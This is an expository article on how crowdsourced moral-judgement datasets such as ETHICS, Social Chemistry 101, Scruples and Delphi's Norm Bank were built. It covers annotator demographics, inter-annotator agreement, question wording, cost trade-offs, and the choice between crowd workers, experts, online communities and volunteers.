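# Crowdsourcing Moral Judgements and Scenarios: Trade-offs, Annotator Demographics and Coverage of Moral Views

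## How crowd workers came to write and judge moral scenarios

A crowdsourced moral dataset pairs short descriptions of behaviour with people's judgements of whether it is acceptable or wrong. Natural language processing researchers began building large ones around 2020. They paid crowd workers to do most of the work. These workers take small jobs through an online platform, often Amazon Mechanical Turk in those years, and earn a fee for each. Researchers could use the data to train a language model to predict how people would judge a new case, or to test a model that someone else had trained.

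Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) built Delphi, a system that answers moral questions about everyday life. In *Can machines learn morality?*, they gave two reasons to ask a crowd instead of writing down principles. They argued that machines could not apply an abstract rule such as "it's wrong to lie" when it conflicts with another, but could learn patterns from many examples. They also argued that people have never agreed on the general principles, so scientists who programmed some in would be imposing their own. They followed a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested collecting people's judgements of particular cases and looking for the pattern in them, but never tried it.

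### One sentence, from writer to model

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) released ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples, with *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. For one part of ETHICS, a worker on Mechanical Turk wrote two similar scenarios, one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and one in which the narrator does not. An item is one scenario, action or statement that people are to judge, such as "I used the food with permission" from this part of ETHICS.

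Five other workers then each gave the sentence a moral label, judging whether the narrator had clearly done wrong. The researchers kept an item only if at least four of the five agreed, a rule known as a consensus filter. This sentence passed. The researchers reduced its five labels to one, "not wrong", and treated it the same whether the vote had been unanimous or four to one.

In 2021 Jiang and colleagues added the sentence to Delphi's training data. Delphi had to answer in words, but ETHICS gave each sentence only one of two labels, so they chose a phrase for each label from a list they had written by hand. For this sentence, the phrase was "It's good". They also used a template to turn the sentence into a question, "Is I used the food with permission a good behavior?", with the same answer. Training then adjusted the model until it tended to produce that answer for that input.

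The workers had said only that the act was not clearly wrong. Eating food one has permission to eat is hardly praiseworthy, and the change from "not wrong" to "good" came from a word list, with no annotator involved. The error is harmless here but could matter more for an act that people merely tolerate.

### Writers and annotators

In the example, writers compose scenarios and annotators (called raters in some studies) label them. If either group's demographic make-up differs from that of the people whose views the dataset is meant to record, the dataset has a demographic skew. The resulting harm depends on which group differs.

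Writers decide which situations a dataset covers, and annotators decide what counts as wrong in them. If few of the writers have cared for a dying parent, the dataset will have little about what one owes a dying parent, and hiring more annotators will not help because they see only what the writers wrote. If the writers are varied but nearly all the annotators share one religion, the labels on contested situations will lean toward that religion's views. This bias is easier to find and fix than a missing situation, because a researcher can have other people label the same items and compare the results.

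In practice these jobs overlap, and the writer's moral view often ends up as the label. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) took 104,000 one-line situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories, and used 137 workers to build a corpus from them. Workers read a situation and wrote rules of thumb that it brought to mind, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", 292,000 in all. A worker, usually not the one who wrote the rule, then labelled how good or bad the action is, whether it is legal and how many people would probably agree with the rule. On the good-or-bad question, annotators were instructed to transcribe the judgement already in the rule, not to give their own. Those who disagreed could show it only by estimating that few people would accept the rule. So Reddit users strongly influenced which situations appeared, and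 whoever wrote the rule decided what was wrong.

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) combined writing and judging in a single task. A worker chose one of three norms from Social Chemistry 101, with the controversial ones already removed, and wrote a seven-sentence story around it. In the story, a character pursues a goal by one action that follows the norm and by another that breaks it, so the worker labels each action by writing it. A validation round cut about 14,000 stories to 12,000.

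Scruples (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) instead took both its scenarios and its judgements from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. The dataset contains 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 verdicts from commenters. It keeps the label distribution, the share of people who gave each answer, whereas ETHICS kept only the most common answer. Paid workers labelled a smaller companion set of 10,000 pairs of actions, with at least five annotators per pair judging which action was less ethical. In one pair, all five judged asking a mother and grandmother to hush their toddler in a library less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

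### Pooling the datasets into Delphi

Jiang and colleagues combined these four sources with the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a set of online posts that workers had marked for offensive content and stereotypes. They called the result the Commonsense Norm Bank and said it contained 1.7 million judgements.

| Source of the material | Examples in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101, actions to judge | 971,620 |
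| Social Chemistry 101, rules to accept or reject | 477,514 |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 |
| Scruples, pairs of actions to compare | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 28,242 |
| ETHICS, short everyday scenarios | 20,948 |
| Total | 1,670,620 |

The total counts examples in the form prepared for Delphi, including about 282,000 held back from training to check the model. People made far fewer judgements than that. For example, each of the 12,000 stories in Moral Stories has two actions, and Jiang and colleagues wrote every action in six ways: alone, with the situation, with the situation and the intention, and each of those again as a question. This turned 12,000 stories into 144,000 examples. A program also created more examples from rules of thumb by reversing the judgement in each ("it is kind" became "it is rude") and marking the reversed version as one to reject.

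Social Chemistry 101 also supplied 87% of the pool, and the norms in Moral Stories came from it too. Most of what the Norm Bank records about right and wrong therefore comes from rules that Social Chemistry 101's small group of workers wrote, usually with one worker per rule.

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi by further training Unicorn on the Norm Bank for about three days. Unicorn is a language model with 11 billion parameters that had already been trained on commonsense questions. Delphi handled small changes of context well. For example, it classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. A public demonstration drew more than four million queries and plenty of criticism.

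In its best-known result, Delphi was right on 92.8% of examples it had not seen, against 60.2% for GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, but the two figures measure different things. Delphi's is the average of two human ratings (91.2% and 94.3%), in which three crowd workers per example voted on whether its worded answer was plausible. GPT-3's is its accuracy at choosing between two categories with no examples to learn from. When GPT-3 saw 30 examples first and workers rated its answers in the same way, it reached 82.8%, still clearly behind Delphi by about ten points. On the harder task of sorting actions into good, neutral and bad, Delphi matched the labels 80.4% of the time. Because crowd workers both supplied the training judgements and rated the answers, the 92.8% score shows how well Delphi predicted the judgements of people like them.

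The 2025 journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, says more plainly that the annotators were mainly educated, white crowd workers in the United States. The researchers had no direct access to the people who labelled the original datasets and relied on what the source papers reported. They added newer models to the comparison, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. They also tested a hybrid that checks Delphi's answers against ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert. It scored 3.7 points higher on difficult questions from the public and 2.0 points lower on the Norm Bank. They write that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions.

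### What the data does now

Delphi is no longer current, but the datasets it drew on are still regularly used, mostly as tests. Moral Stories, the easiest of them, no longer separates models. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), every model scored 100% on it, while scores on ETHICS ranged from 67% to 84%. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) uses 2,000 ETHICS items to test whether social pressure moves a model towards or away from the benchmark's answer, without treating that answer as moral truth.

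Safety evaluations can be less careful. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) tests whether language models stay ethically aligned after they are compressed to make them smaller and cheaper to run. It tests them on the short ETHICS scenarios, both in normal use and under prompts designed to break their safeguards, and treats higher accuracy as stronger ethical alignment. But accuracy here measures agreement with the majority of five workers in 2020, which is weak evidence for that conclusion.

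The labels have also become preference data, records of which of two answers is better. Developers use such data to train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, turned ETHICS and Moral Stories into pairs, with the acceptable option marked as preferred, and tested 27 models. The five they studied closely picked the preferred option in 88% to 95% of Moral Stories pairs and 70% to 75% of ETHICS pairs. The ETHICS figure depends heavily on the prompt's wording. On correctly matched everyday scenarios, one model scored 39.4% with a neutral prompt and 99.6% with explicit instructions. A low score on old crowd labels may therefore reflect the prompt's wording more than the model's values.

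In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) had four models label moral items themselves by searching for the most coherent set of answers, then trained the models on those answers. On a sample of 2,024 Norm Bank items, three of the four agreed with the crowd's labels slightly more often after this training than after training on those labels directly. The method may save developers the cost of new training labels, but the study still needed existing human labels to evaluate the models.

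### When annotators disagree

An answer key is of little use if the people who made it could not agree on the answers. Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which annotators give the same item the same label. The simplest measure, the percentage of matching labels, overstates agreement because some labels match by chance. If annotators assign labels at random and 90% of all labels are "acceptable", two labels on the same item will still match 82% of the time.

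Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ, the observed disagreement, is the share of label pairs on the same item that differ. Dₑ, the expected disagreement, is the share that would differ if one drew pairs at random from all the labels in the dataset, regardless of item. Alpha is 1 when annotators always agree, 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, as in the random example above, and negative when they disagree more than chance would produce. For graded answers, such as a scale from very bad to very good, researchers can count a small difference between two labels as less disagreement than a large one.

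A large dataset could have five labels per item and a four-to-one split on every item, with half the items leaning towards "wrong" and half towards "acceptable". Four of the ten pairs of labels on each item would differ, so Dₒ would be 0.4. The labels overall would be evenly divided, so Dₑ would be about 0.5. Alpha would then be 1 − 0.4/0.5, or 0.2, which most researchers would call poor, yet every item would pass the ETHICS filter. If half the items were unanimous instead, alpha would rise to 0.6.

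A low alpha does not show why annotators disagree. Some may be careless, clicking through to collect the fee, and these annotators tend to differ from the others on all kinds of items, including ones nobody else finds hard. An item may also be unclear, so that annotators are judging different events. Hendrycks and colleagues had ten workers in India relabel each short everyday scenario in their test set. The Indian majority matched the original label 93.9% of the time, and the researchers attributed many of the mismatches to idioms and other misunderstandings, and only a small fraction to culture. They did not ask the workers for reasons, so this explanation is a guess, and the test used only items that had already passed a consensus filter. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), annotators judge items drawn from ETHICS and, when they call an action wrong, choose among ten grounds such as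 harm, broken promises or injustice. Their choices show when people share a verdict but not the reason for it.

The remaining cause of disagreement is real moral difference. Careful people understand the same sentence the same way and still judge it differently. Lourie and colleagues found many of their anecdotes divisive and argued that a model should predict how judgements split. If people divide 60 to 40 on an item, even a perfect predictor that must give one answer will mispredict about 40% of their judgements. Yet when Lourie and colleagues collected judgements on paired actions, they screened workers with a program that infers each worker's reliability from agreement with the others. On a contested item, such a program can rate a conscientious worker with minority views much like one who is not reading.

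## Deciding whose moral views to record and what to ask

Whether a view is in the minority depends on which people are counted, so before anyone writes a scenario, researchers have to decide whose moral views the dataset will record and what to ask those people. Suppose one item reads "I read my teenage daughter's messages because I was worried about her", and 70 of 100 annotators call it wrong. A researcher could base any of four claims on that result, and each claim needs very different evidence.

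### From "our annotators think" to "it is wrong"

The modest claim is that 70% of these annotators think the act was wrong. To support it, the researcher has to show that the annotators read the sentence, understood it and gave their own opinion, and should also record who they were. Almost any carefully run crowd project can do this.

"Most adults in the United States think it was wrong" is a claim about a target population, the people whose moral views the dataset is meant to record. For such a claim, how the researcher found the annotators matters much more than how many labels they gave. A hundred thousand labels from people who resemble one another give a precise estimate of what people like them think, but not necessarily of what all adults think. High inter-annotator agreement doesn't show that the sample is representative either, since the annotators may agree simply because they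 are similar. The researcher needs a sample drawn from all adults, or a comparison with a survey that had one.

The claim that "almost everyone thinks it was wrong" also needs evidence from the groups most likely to dissent. If a religious community makes up 4% of a country and all its members reject a judgement that everyone else accepts, a perfect national poll will still show 96% agreement. So the researcher has to specify which population "everyone" refers to and look for dissenters within it.

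ETHICS comes close to this claim, with "shared human values" in its title. Hendrycks and colleagues collected the data from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. They avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and their consensus filter removed the remaining disputed items. These choices are reasonable for a test of clear cases, but the resulting dataset cannot show how far people agree about morality.

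Claims about what annotators, Americans or nearly all people think are descriptive, and a better survey could refute them. "It was wrong to read the messages" is a prescriptive claim. It concerns how people should act, and no survey can settle it alone. To draw such a conclusion from labels, a researcher also needs a moral argument, for instance that people's judgements are evidence of what is right unless there is some reason to distrust them. Rawls's later position was similar. According to Jiang and colleagues, he held that principles of justice should sometimes override the judgements a researcher collects, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

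Researchers easily confuse these claims. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the everyday-morality part of ETHICS tests knowledge of what should be rather than what is, but a model passes by predicting what most of the workers said. Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi's yes/no labels as showing whether "general society" agrees with a statement, but most of those statements began as a rule that one worker wrote. The word "diverse" can cause similar confusion. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an early response to Delphi, pointed out that it might mean varied moral views, annotators from varied backgrounds or simply varied text. The Delphi team had pooled five datasets, which gave them some variety of text, but they had little evidence of varied views or backgrounds.

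### Own views, guesses about others and transcriptions

The wording of the question limits which of these claims the answers can support. Here are three ways to ask about the daughter's messages.

| Question | Possible answer | What the answer means |
|---|---|---|
| Do you think it was morally wrong to read the messages? | Yes | This annotator disapproves. |
| What share of adults in your country would say it was morally wrong? | About 75% | This annotator believes that disapproval is common. The annotator may not share it, and may be mistaken. |
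| A rule says, "It's wrong to read your child's messages." How bad does the rule say this is? | Bad | This annotator understood the rule. Nobody's approval or disapproval is on record except the rule writer's. |

If 40% of annotators disapprove of an action but the average guess is that 75% of others do, the data may still be sound, because people may believe the norm is stricter than it is. Either answer can be useful. Software that helps a newcomer avoid giving offence may need data on what people expect of one another. A record of moral views needs the annotators' own opinions, so reporting their guesses about others as opinions would be a mistake.

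In Social Chemistry 101, workers transcribed the judgement in each rule and then guessed how many people would agree with it. Forbes and colleagues designed the task this way so that controversial rules would stay in the data, marked as controversial. The question began "What portion of people probably agree that", and the options were "almost no one", about 5–25%, about 50%, about 75–90% and over 90%. The example for 50% was "It's okay to have an abortion", and the example for over 90% was "It's bad to deliberately hurt your pets".

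This is a sensible way to keep one worker from erasing another's view, but the question doesn't specify which people it means. One worker might picture the neighbours and another the whole country. Other questions in the same task are more specific, but their frames of reference differ. Workers judged legality "where you live" and cultural pressure by what "you (or those you know)" feel. A single row of the dataset can therefore contain the rule writer's opinion, a guess about people in general, a belief about local law and a report of pressure felt by the worker or people they know.

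Merging answers like these into one number is risky because different answers can get the same score. For one chart, Forbes and colleagues multiplied each rule's judgement, from −2 for very bad to +2 for very good, by the estimated agreement, from 0 to 4. A judgement of "very bad" that about half of people are estimated to share scores −2 × 2 = −4, the same as a judgement of "bad" that nearly everyone is estimated to share (−1 × 4). They warn that the chart is only illustrative. The labels for Delphi came from the judgement and its wording, not from the agreement estimate.

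For the part of ETHICS on well-being, workers wrote pairs of scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, from the perspective of a typical person from the US. Other workers ranked the pairs again, and the researchers discarded those with substantial disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues asked for a typical American's perspective because people's preferences differ, and this probably made the rankings more uniform. But workers can agree about the typical American because they share a stereotype, and nobody checked the rankings against the preferences of a sample of Americans.

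Question wording also matters, because words like "should" and "bad" don't always express a moral judgement. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, observed that "should I do my homework?" can be about what one wants, what would serve one's goals or what the rules require, and only the last is a moral question. When asked about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, Delphi answered "It's bad", which is sound health advice but hardly a moral judgement. Asking whether something is "morally wrong" instead of "bad" removes some of this confusion.

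Jiang and colleagues found a related problem when they tested Delphi on 8,094 statements about human rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements, but only 0.2% after they changed "have" to "should have". The original wording can be read as a description of the world, where poor people often lack rights in practice, and the change rules out that reading. Human annotators could easily interpret the original wording in different ways, and their labels would then look like moral disagreement.

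### Yes or no, a scale, a ranking or "it depends"

A yes/no question is quick to answer and easy to count, but each annotator decides where to draw the line between yes and no. The word "clearly" in the ETHICS question puts every doubtful case under "not wrong". An annotator who finds reading the messages slightly wrong and one who finds it admirable would give the same label, and nobody could recover the difference from the labels later.

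A five-point scale lets annotators record degrees of moral acceptability. For *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) generated 8,444 images of situations from the Norm Bank and paired each image with several possible actions. Annotators in the United States and United Kingdom answered the question "How morally acceptable is this action in this context?" on a scale from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable). Three annotators rated each of 21,977 scenarios, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.74, which is good agreement for moral ratings.

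The score for each scenario is the mean of its three ratings. A mean of 3 may come from three people who each chose 3, or from a 1, a 3 and a 5. Park and colleagues kept the scenarios with widely spread ratings and reported an average standard deviation of 0.68. A single rating of 3 is also ambiguous, since an annotator may choose it for an action that is morally neutral, for one whose good and bad sides balance, or because they are unsure.

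They also used the ratings to rank actions that share an image, counting only pairs whose means differ by at least one point, because smaller gaps could be ordinary variation. They then held out one annotator at a time and compared that person's ordering with the other two's. The held-out annotators scored 71.8%, with half credit for ties, so individuals often disagreed even about pairs whose means were at least a point apart. The six AI models they tested scored between 53% and 62%.

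An AI model also rated each scenario, and when an annotator's rating differed from the model's by a point or more, the interface prompted the annotator to confirm it. This happened for 24% of scenarios, and annotators changed their rating in 366 of those 5,284 cases. Because the prompts appeared only when ratings differed from the model's, they could have shifted the data from annotators' own views toward the model's. The harm is probably small, since the changed ratings make up under 2% of the dataset.

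Ranking two scenarios avoids the problem that one person's 4 may be another's 3. Hendrycks and colleagues chose it for pleasantness because they thought a coarse scale would struggle to separate similar scenarios, and because the numbers on such a scale have no natural zero or unit. They trained models to give each scenario *s* a score *U(s)*, using the loss

−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

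for each pair in which workers preferred s₁. The loss shrinks as the preferred scenario's score rises above the other's. Only the difference counts, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing.

For the same reason, a ranking cannot show where "acceptable" ends. In one ETHICS pair, learning on one's birthday that one has cancer ranks as more pleasant than learning it at one's wedding, though both are awful. The Scruples annotators who judged hushing a toddler less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's eggs may have thought neither was wrong. Rankings of some pairs also don't guarantee a sensible order for the rest. One trained model scored winning $100,000 above winning $101,000.

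Some annotators may not want to answer because the scenario leaves out a detail that matters. Reading the daughter's messages may seem fine if she has talked about suicide and wrong if the parent is merely curious, and a forced choice makes each annotator imagine one version. An "it depends" option would record the problem, and asking what the answer depends on would give the researcher two better scenarios. But annotators can think of exceptions to almost any scenario. ETHICS treats "I broke into a building" as wrong even though a firefighter might have to do it, and annotators free to imagine firefighters could answer "it depends" for much of the dataset. The best compromise seems to be to tell annotators to assume ordinary circumstances and to offer "it depends" for cases where those circumstances still leave the matter open.

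That option should be separate from "I don't understand this" and "I would rather not answer". Forbes and colleagues let workers mark a rule as confusing, vague or low quality, which they did for 2% of rules. Workers could also decline to write rules for situations marked as dark or disturbing, such as suicide, torture or abuse. This is considerate to workers, but it can reduce the data on some of the gravest subjects. If researchers then delete all the abstentions, the remaining people will look more certain and more united than the original group was.

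### Whether the common answer is the right one

Talat and colleagues argue that even an accurate record of how a population judges each item should not serve as a moral guide. Crowds are good at answering some questions. When visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, the mean of their guesses was very close to the actual weight, which a scale could confirm. Moral questions have no such check, they argue, so treating the average judgement as correct misunderstands what kind of question it is.

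Their argument doesn't depend on whether moral truths exist. The errors in the ox guesses averaged out because some people guessed too high and others too low. A shared prejudice pushes most people's judgements the same way, so adding annotators only measures the prejudice more precisely. Talat and colleagues point to hostility towards Roma people, which is a majority view in parts of Europe, and to past majorities that accepted slavery. Societies changed such views because dissenters argued against them, and dissenters have nobody to argue with when the common answer comes from a model.

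This worry predates Delphi. Researchers had used answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, to infer how much value people place on different victims. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objected that the respondents may have been expressing personal desires and prejudices, which differ from values such as equality and justice.

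Wide agreement is still decent evidence on everyday matters, such as whether to run a blender at 5am. Researchers who write in principles instead of following the majority risk imposing their own. Talat and colleagues would avoid both approaches. They want specific safety measures, comparable to seat belts, rather than a machine that passes moral judgement.

Jiang and colleagues' main reply is that Delphi is descriptive. They designed it to predict the judgements of participants in the United States, and they released the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing the judgements in it. This is a sound defence of the dataset, because a record of what some people think can be accurate even if those people are wrong. Talat and colleagues accept that such a record might be useful for studying people, provided researchers compare it with established methods such as surveys.

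The reply is weaker for the system's answers. Suppose 60% of the training judgements on some action are "It's wrong" and 40% are "It's okay". The standard training method picks the probability *p* of "It's wrong" that minimises

−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

The minimum is at p = 0.6, so the model internally represents the split fairly well. If the system outputs only its most likely answer, that answer is always "It's wrong", and the user sees neither the 40% nor whose opinions these were. Most Norm Bank rules have a single writer, so in practice opinions are blended more across similar situations than within one item, but the effect on the minority is the same.

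The team's own tests also went beyond description. In the human-rights test, they assumed that all groups should have all the rights and counted every denial as bias. By a purely descriptive standard, a denial would be an error only if the annotators would have disagreed with it, and nobody asked them. The team then picked 78,131 questions from the public demonstration, many about race, gender and other identities, had annotators correct the answers and trained an improved version, which rejected 0.7% of the human-rights statements, down from 1.3%. This was a good thing to do, but they did it because some predictions were unjust, however accurate they might have been. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe it as an approximation to correction from above.

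In use, Delphi's predictions often serve as decisions. The team used Delphi to choose the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories, and Jiang and colleagues report that others used it to steer game-playing agents towards social norms. An agent that avoids an action because Delphi rejects it is following a rule, wherever that rule came from. The public demonstration carried a notice against using its outputs as advice for humans. Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, writing for the Carnegie Council, noted that the notice was not added until days after the launch and doubted that it would stop ordinary users from treating Delphi as a moral authority. They also reported that Delphi judged it okay to spend $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents.

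So the descriptive defence works for the data but not for the verdicts. A developer who lets crowd labels decide what a system may do needs a further reason to count these people's views, perhaps that they are the people affected. Talat and colleagues go further, holding that giving a moral judgement is prescriptive in any context. That seems too strong for an answer such as "about 60% of a group of American crowd workers would call this wrong", which names the group and leaves the decision to the reader.

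The two sides have since moved closer. In *On the Outcomes of Scientific Disagreements on Machine Morality*, a joint talk by Jiang and Talat (2023), Jiang showed that averaging judgements can hide disagreement. If one person calls a lie that protects a friend's feelings bad and another calls it good, the average is "neutral", the same as for wearing a blue shirt, which nobody minds. Jiang then presented Kaleido, a later model that lists the values, rights and duties for and against an action and is not meant to give a verdict or advice. Its training material came from GPT-4, so the choice of which considerations to list began with a language model. When the team showed such lists to 613 people of varied backgrounds, most agreed with most of the entries, though liberals and conservatives differed on a few, such as whether giving people things for free undermines personal responsibility.

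## Choosing between crowd workers, experts, online communities and language models

A language model supplied the considerations for Kaleido, and people checked them. Researchers who have settled on a target population and a question face a similar choice about who or what should answer it. Most have used paid crowds, but they could instead use trained annotators, an online community, unpaid volunteers or a language model. Each of these alternatives lacks something a paid crowd provides.

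### What paid crowds do well and badly

Paying crowd workers lets a researcher control who rates which scenarios. For *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) recruited 400 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for research participants, and randomly assigned each person to rate either 30 short moral scenarios or 30 altered versions of them. Any large difference between the two sets of ratings therefore came from the wording, not the raters. A researcher who collects existing online comments can't randomly assign people in this way.

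Crowd workers also judge separately, while people in a discussion can read one another's answers first. Researchers can easily buy more labels from crowd workers, too. To measure how well people do at their paired-actions task, Lourie and colleagues paid for five extra labels on every pair in their test set.

The usual complaint about crowd workers is that they rush, but this is hard to measure on questions without a right answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had workers tag the themes in excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston, and included questions to check their understanding. Workers failed 11.6% of these checks. The researchers had chosen check questions on which most workers agreed in a trial, but between 7% and 25% of the trial workers had still given the "wrong" answer. The failures may therefore reflect only this existing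 disagreement, and such checks cannot distinguish careless workers from those who read the excerpt differently. On average, workers spent 35 minutes on a task planned for 20 to 30, which doesn't suggest that they rushed.

Lack of context is a more serious problem. Researchers pay by the task, which encourages short items. In the title of one Scruples anecdote, the poster closed the door in a salesperson's face. In the full story, the poster already had insurance and said "Sorry, not interested" first. All seven commenters sided with the poster. Lourie and colleagues built their crowd-labelled pairs from phrases in such titles, so a paid worker would know only that someone had shut a door in someone's face.

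Workers may also have a reason to give the expected answer. For example, the agreement-based screening for Scruples favoured workers who guessed the common answer over those who gave an unusual one, though nobody measured whether workers guessed in this way.

Control over recruitment doesn't remove demographic skew unless researchers use it for that purpose. Of the 374 people Schröder and colleagues kept after an attention check, 18 (about 5%) were Latino, compared with nearly 20% of the national population.

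### What 1,000 scenarios would cost

Suppose a researcher wants labels for 1,000 scenarios and pays $15 an hour, a round figure, not a standard of fair pay. In the theme-tagging experiment, unaided workers averaged 54 seconds per New York excerpt. Those excerpts were about 100 words long and came with seven questions, so 54 seconds is generous for a one-line scenario with a single question and reasonable for a short paragraph. Suppose also that each worker labels 20 scenarios and spends ten minutes on instructions and a short survey, and that the platform adds a fee of one third.

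| | 5 annotators per scenario | 20 annotators per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Labelling time | 75 hours | 300 hours |
| Pay for labelling | $1,125 | $4,500 |
| Workers needed | 250 | 1,000 |
| Pay for instructions and survey | $625 | $2,500 |
| Platform fee | $583 | $2,333 |
| Total | $2,333 | $9,333 |

Giving each worker 100 scenarios would cut the totals to about $1,667 and $6,667, because fewer people would need instructions. But the five-annotator dataset would then contain the views of 50 people instead of 250, so the saving is a poor choice for anyone who wants to record a range of views.

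Having two trained annotators label all 1,000 scenarios, at three minutes per scenario each and $50 an hour, would cost $5,000 and produce 2,000 labels, a tenth of what the larger crowd would produce. Forum verdicts and volunteers' answers cost nothing per label, though someone has to clean the forum data or build a website for the volunteers. A language model could probably label all the scenarios for a few dollars.

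### Trained annotators and moral thinkers

Training is worth paying for when the task requires a skill. For *MFTCXplain*, Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese to identify which moral values each one appealed to. They used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five pairs, such as care and harm or loyalty and betrayal. A small group of graduate-level annotators, all native speakers, chose up to three of the ten categories for each tweet, ranked them and highlighted the words that justified each choice. They also marked whether the tweet was hate speech.

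A crowd worker paid for a minute's work would struggle to identify the moral values in a short post. Even experts find this hard, because short posts often only hint at a moral value. *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* (2024) notes that trained annotators vary considerably on such tasks.

Two people labelled each Portuguese tweet, and their agreement was substantial or better in every category by Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two annotators and corrects for chance. Part of that agreement came from a round of discussion in which they cleared up misunderstandings. Discussion is an advantage of a small team because it can fix an unclear instruction halfway through, but the final labels are then no longer two independent opinions.

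The other three languages had one annotator each, so nobody could calculate agreement for them, which weakens the comparison between cultures. Trager and colleagues found that Italian tweets more often appealed to subversion and degradation and Persian ones to authority, and they attribute differences in how hate speech invokes morality to cultural context. But the Italian and Persian labels may also differ because different people assigned them, or because the tweets covered different topics, as many came from collections about Italian politics and immigration. A second annotator per language would have shown how much the labels depended on who assigned them.

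Trager and colleagues had annotators label what a text expresses, which a trained reader can do better than an untrained one. Expertise doesn't help if the question is whether most adults disapprove of an act, because annotators are then giving their own opinions and graduates are an unusual group. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that education and politics may have influenced the labels, and they recorded each annotator's background so that others could check.

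Ethicists and religious scholars can also offer reasoning. In a November post on the forum LessWrong, *Pay people to create high quality alignment training data*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) proposed that AI companies pay scholars, thinkers and moralists from many traditions to write out in detail how they would approach hard scenarios. They would also hold long conversations in which people with different ethical positions play the AI assistant, because talking produces text faster than writing essays. The post suggests collecting two gigabytes or more of material, using most of it for training and keeping some for testing.

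Two gigabytes of English text is roughly 330 million words. Writing that much at 1,000 words an hour would take 330,000 hours and, at $100 an hour, cost about $33 million. This is more than a university group could afford, though a leading AI company could. But a pilot of a few hundred scenarios would be cheap and would show whether the reasoning differs enough between traditions to justify writing the rest.

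Experts from different moral traditions can give the reasons behind a verdict, which crowd datasets mostly lack, but their answers wouldn't show how common any view is. A Catholic moral theologian can explain Catholic teaching on contraception far better than a crowd worker, but many Catholics disagree with that teaching, and a dataset that recorded only the theologian's answers would misrepresent their views. Someone would also have to decide which traditions to include and who speaks for each.

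### Online communities and volunteers

Online communities supply full stories from people who cared about the answer, which is what crowds lack most. The anecdotes in Scruples, which come from Reddit, average about 400 words. Lourie and colleagues chose Reddit partly because fiction and non-fiction tend to misrepresent the situations people encounter, and partly because text written by crowd workers often contains accidental cues that reveal the answer.

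The verdicts were free. They average 19 per anecdote, but a few popular anecdotes with thousands of comments raise that average, and the median is eight. Researchers also cannot order more verdicts for an anecdote that has too few. The data needed a lot of cleaning, since 56% of posts and 21% of comments in samples that the team checked by hand were unusable, for instance because they had been deleted or were too short.

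Lourie and colleagues counted only comments that replied directly to the post, to make the verdicts more independent, but commenters could still read earlier verdicts before writing their own. Commenters also heard only the poster's side of the story. This may partly explain why, in a part of the dataset that the team set aside, 54% of verdicts blamed the other person and 30% blamed the poster.

The bigger difficulty is that the commenters' demographics are largely unknown. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), Russo, Röttger and colleagues collected newer posts from the same forum and found that only a limited number of commenters had stated their age or gender. They had to guess the rest from the other forums where each person posted. Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may be wrong for another, and without demographic data it is hard to tell which community's norms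 these comments reflect.

Public posts are also a poor test for language models because they were probably in the models' training data. Russo and colleagues had a model retell each post in neutral terms, then dropped every retelling that the model could still identify as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas, only 7.2% of the posts. The verdicts came from people who had read the original posts, and they might have judged differently without any details that the retelling lost.

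Volunteers have produced by far the most data. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) put self-driving-car dilemmas online in ten languages and collected 39.61 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age and whether they were crossing legally, and the site drew them from about 26 million combinations. At 54 seconds each and $15 an hour, that many labels would have cost nearly $9 million in wages.

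This scale made it possible to study all nine factors at once and to compare 130 countries. Visitors nearly everywhere preferred saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Muslim-majority countries. Awad and colleagues say that recruiting representative samples in so many countries would have been nearly impossible.

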